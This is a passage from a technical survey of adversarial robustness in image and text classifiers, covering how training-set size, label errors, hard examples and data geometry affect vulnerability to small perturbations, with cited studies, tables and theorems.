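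DINOv2 did best in the 36-model study, but it has no such advantage under white-box attack. *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked DINOv2 networks of 21, 86 and 300 million parameters at a budget of 3/255. The task was to find other photographs of the same building in a collection. Without an attack, the largest network scored about 89% on a measure of how highly it ranked the right pictures. Under every attack, all three networks scored below 1.6%. Neither their curated data nor a fourteenfold increase in model size gave any apparent protection, although the formula for visible alterations predicts a gain of about 14 points from that increase. These results are for image retrieval, but a classifier built on these networks would use the same internal features.

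Training on hundreds of millions of captioned images does not protect CLIP either. *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a defence for CLIP, describes the undefended model as highly vulnerable to attack. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025) report in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* that the undefended model averages 3.65% robust accuracy over 15 data sets. Their main tests allow each colour value to change by only 1/255, an eighth of the change usually allowed on CIFAR-10.

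*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that PGD lowered the accuracy of one vision-language model, LLaVA, by up to 36 points, but that of another, Llama 3.2 Vision, by only about 10, even at large budgets. The paper suggests that more pretraining data may be one reason for the difference, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show whether data is the cause. The damage to Llama 3.2 Vision also stopped growing as the budget increased, which usually means that the attack is failing to find the harmful changes, since a large enough budget lets an attacker erase the image.

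*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), an older benchmark, compares the two kinds of robustness more directly. It tested versions of several architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet against versions that had first trained on the 14-million-image set. The extra data clearly helped with natural variation. For the largest vision transformer, average accuracy over ten test sets, seven of them unlike the training data, rose from 35.4% to 57.4%.

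Under AutoAttack, the same extra data made the vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks more robust but made the Swin networks less robust. All remained much less robust than adversarially trained networks, and model size made little difference. Some of the most accurate networks lost accuracy fastest as the allowed perturbation grew, which suggests that many of their inputs lay close to a decision boundary.

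The benchmark also started adversarial training from networks pretrained in the ordinary way. Pretraining a Swin network on the 14-million-image version shortened its adversarial training but barely changed its final robust accuracy, which was 57.4% at a budget of 4/255, compared with 57.3% from scratch. Starting a vision transformer from CLIP's weights lowered its robust accuracy to 42.8%, from 49.7% when it was trained from scratch.

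### Growing a single training set

Published models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of data. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, kept the network and training method fixed and varied only the training set. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and trained networks on a series of subsets, each containing the previous one. After using all the real images, they added generated ones. They then attacked the images that each network classified correctly and recorded how often the attack failed.

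On all three data sets, the survival rate first fell as the training set grew and then rose, in places to nearly 100%. It began to rise earliest on MNIST, the simplest set, and latest on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues call the period of decline a "robustness trap". They conjecture that more data at first gives the network a more intricate boundary, which is more accurate but passes closer to many inputs. The decline may also partly reflect a change in which images are counted. A network trained on more data classifies harder images correctly, and these are probably easier to flip, so including them lowers the survival rate even if the boundary is no closer to the other images.

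The later rise in robustness, which would imply that enough data makes an ordinary classifier robust, is probably at least partly an artefact of the attacks. As the training set grew, the networks became extremely confident and the gradients that the attacks rely on shrank towards zero. Sun and colleagues argued that the robustness was real because they had not built any defence that hides gradients, but Croce and Hein later showed that extreme confidence alone can defeat PGD. In Sun's experiments, the networks also needed more data to resist the attack that uses their raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, than to resist the other attacks. This would be expected if some of the apparent robustness came from vanishing gradients.

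Carmon and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had no robust accuracy even with 500,000 extra images, which also contradicts the idea that the robustness was real. The turning point may lie at an even larger number of images, but the web-scale models show no sign of one.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation for why accuracy can rise while margins stay small. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

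$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Some features predict the label but are not robust to adversarial perturbation. Ordinary training does not distinguish them from robust features, because using any feature that predicts the label can lower its loss.

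Suppose an input has one sturdy feature, with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class, and 10,000 faint ones, with means of +0.03 or −0.03. All of them have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 barely affects the sturdy one but reverses the average sign of every faint one. If a classifier learns its weights by averaging n labelled examples, as in the earlier Gaussian model, its accuracy is:

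| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.0% | below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Unlimited | 99.9% | 0.5% |

With more data, the classifier learns to use the faint features well, and the attacker exploits those features. A classifier that used only the sturdy feature would have 84.1% standard accuracy and 82.6% robust accuracy, but ordinary training does not favor it. Nearly every input can remain open to attack even with perfect weights, unlike in the earlier million-feature example, where the weakness came from errors in the weights and more examples removed it.

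Ilyas and colleagues built two altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set to test whether real images contain such features. For the first, they recorded an adversarially trained network's internal features for each training image, then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until its features matched. The new image kept the features the robust network used and, as far as possible, no others that predicted the label. A network trained on these images without adversarial training had good standard accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. For the second version, they repeated the procedure using the features of an ordinary network, and the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

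The second version looked completely mislabelled to a person. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. The researchers gave each image a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network assign it to another class, then used that class as the label. A network trained only on these images still classified unaltered test images well. The faint patterns that an attack inserts must therefore also occur in real pictures of cats, and a network can learn the class from them alone. In one variant, every dog received the same wrong label, such as "cat", so the dog's visible features also predicted that label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), a follow-up, notes that networks still learned the faint patterns.

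The first experiment is particularly relevant to the question of quantity. The altered training set had the same number of images as the original and contained less information, yet it gave a more robust classifier under ordinary training. Ordinary data collection does the opposite, since each new photograph brings more of the fragile patterns along with the sturdy ones. (The faint principal components of CIFAR-10, which robust networks can barely use, are probably an example.)

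Fragile features do not account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network's weights and do not add or remove any useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that such examples exist. More data might reduce these bugs, since they arise by accident during training, but the fragile features would still leave the classifier open to attack.

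### Which solution gradient descent finds

Many different networks can fit the same training set, and some are more robust than others. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further ordinary training with gradient descent tends to move it toward solutions that separate the classes with small weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this tendency can produce a non-robust network even when a robust one exists.

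A linear classifier shows the geometry. Take m training examples at right angles to one another, each of length √d. The linear classifier with the smallest weights that separates them points along

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i$$

the sum of all the examples, each multiplied by its label. Every training example is then √(d/m) from the boundary. Two examples are √(2d) apart, however, so a rule that picked the nearest example would withstand any change up to half of that. For 3,072 features and 100 examples, these distances are about 5.5 and 39. With 1,000 examples the first distance shrinks to about 1.8, while the second stays at 39.

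A network with one hidden layer could approximate the nearest-example rule, but training it by gradient descent gives it the same weakness as the linear classifier. The proof shows that moving an example along u raises the input to every hidden unit that counts towards the positive class and lowers the input to every unit that counts against it. A small step along u therefore pushes all the units the wrong way for a negative example, and a small step in the opposite direction does the same for a positive one.

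In this setting more data makes the classifier easier to attack, because each new example adds another direction that the weights have to cover. The proof assumes that the examples are nearly perpendicular, which real photographs are not, and that there are far fewer examples than features. Real training sets contain many similar images. If the examples form k tight clusters at right angles to one another, the distance in the linear example becomes about √(d/k), and adding more examples to the same clusters does not change it. In a related result from 2023, Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient descent on clustered data finds a network that is accurate on new inputs but open to small attacks, even though robust networks exist. Both theorems concern simple networks, so they show only that ordinary training can miss a robust solution even when the data allow one.

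### Text classifiers

An attacker cannot make an arbitrarily small change to a sentence, so attacks on text classifiers are usually limited in how many words they can add. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models into classifiers by fine-tuning each one on 20,000 examples of a task such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. Their main attack searched for ten tokens, or word fragments, that changed the classifier's answer when added to the end of the text.

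The Pythia models, the first family tested, were all pretrained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, so differences among them reflect model size alone. Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with nearly 12 billion. On spam, one model was easier to attack than another with about a fiftieth as many parameters. On judging which of two words was longer, size made no difference to robustness.

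The second family, Qwen2.5, was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens of text, about 60 times as many as Pythia. Its small and large models differed less in robustness than Pythia's did. Howe and colleagues suspect that the size of the pretraining set is part of the reason, but they did not test this by varying the amount of text for any one model.

Training on a small number of attacked examples had a much clearer effect than either size or pretraining data. The researchers attacked 200 training texts, added the attacked versions to the training data with their correct labels, and repeated this against each updated model. After five rounds, or 1,000 attacked texts, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%.

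## Sparse regions, wrong labels and hard examples in the training set

Two training sets of the same size can leave very different shares of inputs open to attack. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, split CIFAR-10's training images into two halves with equal numbers from each class, one of which held the images that are harder for networks to learn. Adversarial training on the easier half gave high robust accuracy and almost no robust overfitting, while training on the harder half gave much lower robust accuracy and much more overfitting. Robustness also depends on how densely the examples cover the space of likely inputs and on how many of them have wrong labels.

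### Distance from the training examples

The local density of a training set at a point measures how many examples lie near that point. One can estimate it by counting the examples within a fixed distance, adding up contributions that shrink with distance (kernel density), or averaging the distances to the k nearest examples. According to *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), all three methods can fail to capture the shape of the regions where adversarial examples lie.

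Distances between raw pixel values are a poor guide to whether two photographs are alike. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, therefore compared the features h(x) that a trained network computes inside itself. (This is a different group from the one that developed TRADES.) Their measure is the average distance from an input to its five nearest training images:

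$$D(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \big\| h(x) - h(x_i) \big\|_2$$

They attacked adversarially trained networks on the test images that each network classified correctly, and grouped those images by the distance D. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks tended to succeed more often as D increased, whether the features used to compute D came from an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. Xiong and colleagues describe several other studies that found adversarial examples mostly in low-density regions. In one of these studies, adversarial examples from such regions were also more likely to fool other models trained on the same data.

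An obvious reason for this pattern is that adversarial training uses only points within the perturbation budget of some training example. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) shows that at realistic training-set sizes these neighbourhoods often cover only a tiny part of the region where attacks can occur. Prach and Lampert estimate that it would take at least 10³¹ images to give a typical CIFAR-10 image a close neighbour, which also suggests that coverage is sparse. A robust network therefore has to generalise from these neighbourhoods to almost all of that region.

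Images far from the training set may be easier to attack because they are blurred, ambiguous or unusual. The correlation between distance and vulnerability therefore does not prove that sparse coverage is the cause.

### Blind spots

Zhang and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem, because it moves the same images slightly away from the training data. With pixel values x on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, they changed each image to

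$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

where α is slightly below 1 and β is zero or slightly above it. This lowers the contrast and turns a black background dark grey. The adversarially trained MNIST network still classified 98.1% to 98.5% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 98.2% of the originals. But when Zhang and colleagues attacked digits with 10% less contrast, the success rate at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 was 75.2%, up from 9.7%.

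Lower contrast makes a fixed budget relatively larger, so they also tried budgets reduced in proportion to α. Success rates were lower but still far above the original in most settings. They follow one quantity closely, which is the brightest value to which the attacker can raise the background. On a scale from 0 to 1, the altered background has a brightness of (1 − α)/2 + β, and the attacker can add the budget to that:

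| α | β | Budget | Brightest reachable background | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

The settings left out of the table fit the same pattern. During training, the attacker could brighten a black background to at most 0.3. The network probably learned to ignore background values up to about 0.3, and it fails when an attacker can go slightly above that.

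Measured from the original test image, all of these attacks change some pixels by more than 0.3, so the network is failing outside the range it was trained for. The failure is still worrying because a person would hardly notice the change in contrast, and a different scanner could cause it by accident. The density measure would not detect the change either, because the altered images were barely farther from the training set by D than the originals. Two defences that train for certified robustness had similar blind spots. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the strongest alteration raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 62.6%.

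Training on images with varied contrast would probably remove these blind spots. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the others for complicated photographs, and they estimate that about half of CIFAR-10's test images already lie in blind spots. That estimate seems to count the images on which an attack succeeds, so it is not independent evidence that the training set covers those images poorly.

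### How one wrong label exposes its neighbours

A classifier interpolates its training set if it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. Large networks can do this with little loss of standard accuracy, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) showed that such overfitting can still seriously reduce robustness.

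Suppose all inputs fall into K equally common clusters, each with a radius of ρ and a single true class. Someone has labelled one picture in a cluster of dogs as a cat, and the classifier has learned to output "cat" at exactly that point. No two points in the cluster are more than 2ρ apart, so an attacker who can change an input by up to 2ρ can turn any picture in the cluster into the mislabelled one. A single wrong label therefore makes the whole cluster vulnerable, even if the classifier is right about every other point.

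With n training examples and a share η of wrong labels, the expected share of inputs in a cluster with at least one wrong label is

$$1 - \Big(1-\frac{\eta}{K}\Big)^{n} \;\approx\; 1 - e^{-\eta n / K}$$

For 1,000 clusters this gives:

| Training examples | 1% of labels wrong | 0.1% wrong | 0.01% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

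At a fixed label error rate, a training set ten times as large contains ten times as many wrong labels, and the additional ones fall in clusters that had none before. A developer who multiplies the training set by 100 has to cut the label error rate from 1% to 0.01% to keep exposure at 9.5%. Standard accuracy does not measure this exposure, all of which is boundary error, because a classifier that is wrong only at isolated points is right on practically every new input.

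Sanyal and colleagues' theorem covers clusters of unequal size and any classifier that fits all its training labels. With K equal clusters and a fraction η of wrong labels, (K/η) ln(K/δ) training examples are enough to expose every cluster to adversarial examples with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 990,000 examples give a probability of at least 95%.

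Real inputs do not come in tidy clusters of a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed that assumption. Let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the region that contains all inputs. If

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{8N}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then every interpolating classifier has a robust error of at least 25% at budget ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof sets aside the balls that hold very little of the data and shows that each remaining ball almost certainly contains a wrong label. With N = 1,000 and the same rates as before, the bound requires about 8.5 million examples, so the more general assumptions cost both sample size and strength of guarantee.

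Theorists have found the same effect in regression, where the task is to predict a number. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that fitting noise can make the error under attack grow without limit even when the true function is robust. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) finds a "curse of sample size", in which more training data makes methods that fit their data exactly less robust. Methods that fit their data loosely can still reach the best possible rate of convergence.

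### Why networks suffer sooner than the bound requires

For real images, N is extremely large. Paleka and Sanyal calculate that their theorem would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples to guarantee anything about MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.2. Yet wrong labels noticeably harm networks trained on 50,000 images.

A better proof of the same kind could not close this gap. Paleka and Sanyal describe data spread over a high-dimensional sphere, where some classifier can fit 1.01^d examples, with d the number of features, and still be robust almost everywhere. This holds for any proportion of wrong labels. With 3,072 features, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion. The classifier can be robust because the mislabelled points are so far apart that few inputs are close enough for an adversarial perturbation to reach one.

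Networks must therefore be fitting wrong labels in a more complicated way than necessary. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line in a plane. One classifier fits each mislabelled point by changing its answer only in a tiny interval around that point. Another can fit the point only with a T-shaped region, whose stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide head lies just above the line. This second classifier still classifies inputs beneath the head correctly, but a small upward shift makes it misclassify them. With such regions, a handful of wrong labels can make a constant share of all inputs vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

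Experiments by Sanyal and colleagues suggest that networks behave somewhat like this. They took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. When the noise was strong enough for a network to tell individual examples apart, the network fitted the wrong labels. For a range of mislabelling rates, its error without an attack stayed near zero while its error under attack jumped. In the network's internal features, the adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. With very weak noise, the network could not fit the wrong labels and remained accurate and robust.

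After 20 training steps, the network had learned the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones. Adversarial examples were much rarer at that point than after 160 steps, when the network had fitted both. Stopping training early therefore protects against wrong labels as well as robust overfitting.

Sanyal and colleagues also report that adversarial training avoids learning some wrong labels. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, and an adversarially trained network then got 997 training images wrong, of which 994 had random labels. But about 8,100 training images must have had wrong labels, so the network still learned nearly nine-tenths of the wrong labels.

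Adversarial training can itself create label errors. Xiong and colleagues describe work showing that an attacked image does not always still fit the label training assigns to it, and that these mismatches become more common as the budget grows.

### Which wrong labels matter most

Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling errors, which are not random, reduced adversarial robustness less than random errors did on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained networks on versions of the data sets relabelled by human annotators, with about 9% and 40% of labels wrong respectively, and compared them with networks trained on the same share of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

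The likely reason is that annotators mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours, so each wrong label exposes few inputs. Suppose 100 large clusters hold half of all inputs and 10,000 small clusters hold the other half. A hundred wrong labels scattered at random expose about 20% of inputs, nearly all in the large clusters. If all hundred fall in small clusters, they expose 0.5% of inputs.

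Developers who want robustness should therefore prioritize correcting label errors among ordinary-looking images. Starting with the strangest images may uncover more mistakes, but each correction protects fewer inputs. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* supports this with an experiment on adversarially trained networks. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images steadily lowered robust accuracy as training went on, whereas random labels on the 5,000 hardest made little difference.

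More detailed labels may also help. CIFAR-100's classes fall into broad groups. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network to predict the groups and another to predict the individual classes, then added up the second network's class scores within each group. The second network had a lower error under attack at every budget they tried.

However, cleaning labels will not make an ordinarily trained network robust. CIFAR-10's standard labels contain few errors, but such a network trained on them has no robust accuracy at 8/255.

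### Examples that are hard to learn

A correctly labelled image can still make an adversarially trained network worse. Dong and colleagues scored each training image by its learning stability, the share of passes through the data in which the network classified the attacked image correctly. The ranking was similar across network designs and training methods. The least stable images looked ambiguous to people, but most were not simply mislabelled.

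Dong and colleagues then removed images and trained again with early stopping, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Removing random images quickly reduced robust accuracy. When they removed the least stable images first, it fell by less than one point until they had removed 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, removing a small number of the least stable images raised robust accuracy slightly.

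They also found that robust overfitting disappeared once they had removed about 30% of CIFAR-10 in this order, but not when they removed images at random. This complicates the view that robust overfitting comes from having too little data, since the smaller training set led to less robust overfitting. The two accounts may be compatible, since a rare kind of image is hard partly because the training set has few others like it, and extra data would supply some.

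Hyungyu Lee and colleagues take this further in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Lee's group ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often a network got the unaltered image wrong during training, then removed the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest. They measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with an adaptive version of the automatic attacks:

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
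|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% | 35.4 points |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% | 37.6 points |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% | 31.3 points |

Only 1.6 points of the 4-point fall in boundary error come from better robustness. The rest comes from images that the network used to misclassify only when they were attacked and now misclassifies even without an attack.

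Two further tests suggest that networks memorize the hardest images rather than learning anything general from them. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images was as high as 100% when they were included in training and about zero when they were left out. An ordinary network trained on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% standard accuracy, almost as high as with the 10,000 easiest. An adversarially trained network given the same hard images reached 19.92% standard accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, and the robust figure is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

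### The model behind the experiments

Lee and colleagues explain these results with a two-class model. Every input has many weak features that an attacker can reverse. Normal examples also have one robust feature. Hard examples instead have a "memorization feature", which predicts the label strongly on training inputs but only weakly on new ones. When the training set has m normal and n hard examples, adversarial training gives no weight to the weak features and weights the robust and memorization features in the ratio m to n. Robust accuracy on new inputs of both kinds then falls as n grows, according to their theorems.

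The predicted fall in robust accuracy on normal inputs is negligible. These inputs have no memorization feature, so a smaller weight on the sturdy feature shrinks the score but cannot change its sign. The weight matters only if the classifier adds a constant to every score, and the best constant here is zero because the two classes mirror each other. Even with a constant of 0.2, a sturdy feature that averages 2 and a budget of 1, adding one hard example for every four normal ones lowers robust accuracy on normal inputs only from 83.65% to 83.62%.

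The model predicts a larger loss of robust accuracy on hard inputs, where a classifier that would otherwise have guessed now relies on a feature that the attacker can reverse. But a real network that has not trained on the hardest images already has almost no robust accuracy on them, so training on them can't lower it much. The model therefore does not explain the gain from removing hard examples. Dong and colleagues conjecture that networks lose robust features while they are trained to fit hard images. Lee's group observed that robust accuracy on test images began to drop just as robust accuracy on the hardest training images began to climb, which fits this conjecture better.

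### Softer labels instead of deletion

Removing hard images lowers standard accuracy, and it is difficult to know how many to remove. In Lee's experiments, robust accuracy improved until about 20% of CIFAR-10 had been removed and then declined, and the best percentage to remove changed with the budget.

Their remedy keeps every image but asks for less confidence on the hard ones. Normally the training target gives the labelled class a probability of 1. Lee and colleagues record each image's difficulty for 90 passes, rescale it to a number s between 0 and 1, and then set the target for the labelled class to

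$$\lambda(s) = 1 - (1-\lambda_{\min})\,s$$

The easiest image keeps a target of 1 and the hardest gets λ_min, with the remainder split equally among the other classes. The network therefore gains less by memorizing the hardest image.

Softening labels according to difficulty raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.80% to 54.03% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.13%. Softening all labels equally by the same average amount gave only 51.99% robust accuracy, so matching the amount to the difficulty matters. Robust accuracy also rose on CIFAR-100, from 27.36% to 29.33%, and on SVHN, from 35.20% to 42.01%. Measured with plain PGD, the SVHN gain was much larger, from 52.88% to 76.53%, which suggests that softer labels hinder PGD more than they improve robustness.

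### Concentrating on hard examples

Some methods give hard examples more weight, on the reasoning that attackers will flip the inputs near the decision boundary. Dong and colleagues tested one such method, GAIRAT. It raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 52.07% to 59.51% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 48.12% to 32.34%. They suspect that hard images from different classes lie so close together that fitting them distorts the loss surface and makes gradient-based attacks less effective.

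That result is another reason to doubt the PGD figures that Ye and colleagues report. Their best method also favours images near the boundary, though it is milder than GAIRAT because the remaining images stay in training unaltered.

*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for concentrating on small margins. Its method compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one and gives priority to the synthetic images with the smallest margins under attack. Across six attacks, including strong standard ones, robust accuracy was 2.8% higher on average than with earlier robust methods of this kind. The paper's theory is less convincing because it is about enlarging the smallest margin in the set, whereas robust accuracy depends on how many inputs have a positive margin. Training could focus on a single hopelessly ambiguous photograph without making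 any other input more robust. Synthetic images may avoid this problem, because the method can alter an ambiguous image instead of having to fit it.

### Collecting more or choosing better

A classifier still needs many training examples even when they are chosen carefully. Removing images at random lowered robust accuracy in Dong's experiments, so a larger sample of the same mixture is still better, even with its hard images. Lee and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison on CIFAR-10 between adding images and handling hard ones better. With the TRADES loss, softer labels alone raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 55.19%. Carmon's method, which adds 500,000 web images, reached 57.26%, and the two together reached 57.81%. The extra images alone therefore raised accuracy about three times as much as softer labels alone, and softer labels added only 0.55 points once the extra images were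 included.

Wrong labels are a stronger reason not to enlarge a training set for its own sake. If the network fits every label and the share of wrong labels stays the same as the set grows, the theorems imply that a large enough set will leave the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples than a smaller one would. Nobody has shown how large that is for real images. Stopping training early or softening the labels weakens this argument because the network then no longer fits every label.

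The experiments above did not test removing duplicates, but the cluster example suggests that an exact copy with the same label covers no new region of input space and exposes no new inputs to attack. Such copies make a training set look larger than it is. Near-copies with different labels are more useful to find, because at least one of the labels is probably wrong and a classifier that fits both must place its boundary between them. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Xiong and colleagues describe a method that removes as few examples as possible until no two with different labels are close enough for an attacker to turn both into the same input. This method improved robustness.

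Removing hard examples can cause errors on rare inputs that average accuracy may not reveal. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fail to learn rare but correctly labelled images, such as an unusual kind of cat, and then misclassify similar images in the test set. Difficulty scores cannot reliably distinguish such an image from a mislabelled one, so deleting the hardest fifth of a training set may also delete the only examples of some inputs the classifier will meet in use.

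## How much vulnerability comes from the data distribution itself

Even with unlimited training data, a learner could at best find the most robust classifier that the data distribution allows, and that classifier may still leave some inputs open to attack. Published theorems put the unavoidable share of such inputs anywhere from zero to nearly 100%, depending on what they assume about the data. Measurements on real images put it well below the boundary error of most actual classifiers.

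### A small cap on a large sphere

The most pessimistic theorems rest on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. In such a distribution, any region with a noticeable share of the probability is close to almost all other inputs. If a classifier is wrong throughout such a region, most inputs are close to an error.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues worked out how much vulnerability comes from the data distribution for two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each input is a random point on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on.

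Suppose the classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap, which is everything on one side of a plane. Each coordinate of a random point on this sphere roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The cap therefore begins at a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, while a typical point has a height near zero. However the errors are arranged, the average distance to the nearest one is at most about

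$$d = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For 500 dimensions this gives:

| Share of inner sphere misclassified | Greatest possible average distance to an error | Smallest possible share within 0.1 of an error | Smallest possible share within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 46% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 20% | 92% |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.6% | 39% |

These distances are short, since two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart. In three dimensions, by contrast, only about 4% of a sphere's surface lies within 0.2 of a cap that covers 1% of the surface.

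Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then attacked it by moving points along their own sphere, so that the true class could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average. Networks of three different designs all came close to the largest average distance theoretically possible for their error rates.

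The limit applies only to classifiers that make errors, and a perfect classifier exists for this data set. It checks whether the input's distance from the centre is above or below 1.15, and it withstands any change smaller than 0.15. Gilmer's group also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With 50 million training examples, it separated the spheres perfectly. When trained on only one million, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was badly warped in most directions and it had adversarial examples.

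*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. The method works because distances between random points are almost constant in high dimensions. A point on the inner sphere is about 1.41 from other inner points and about 1.64 from outer ones. The distribution therefore allows a robust classifier, and the vulnerability in Gilmer's experiments came from the learning method and the amount of data.

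### Theorems for other kinds of data

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved limits for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which makes each image a point in a cube. They assume that no part of the cube holds more than U times the probability of a given class that it would hold if the class were spread evenly. Take any classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to that class. For a Euclidean budget of ε, the share of the class that it gets wrong or that an attacker can flip is at least

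$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

(The published formula has 2π in the exponent, but the inequality behind it gives only π.)

If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2. The bound is then 71% at a budget of 0.5 and 98.6% at a budget of 1, in any number of dimensions. Opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart for images the size of CIFAR-10's, so both budgets are very small.

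The bound weakens quickly as the data become less evenly spread. At a budget of 0.5, it is zero by the time U reaches 7. If a class used only half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the bound would be zero up to a budget of about 26. The bound is therefore uninformative for natural images at the usual budgets.

It is also uninformative for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and a better proof would not change that, because vulnerability also depends on how the images are labelled. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, compare two labelling rules for images spread evenly over the cube. If the label depends only on whether the first colour value is above one half, 6.3% of images are within 8/255 of the boundary. If it depends on whether the average of all values is above one half,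 almost every image is that close, because the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.005 and an attacker can shift them by 0.031. A classifier can reach 100% standard accuracy under either rule.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption, that a smooth generator produces the images. The generator turns d random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, into an image. Smooth here means that moving its input by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share whose predicted class an attacker can change with a budget of η is at least

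$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

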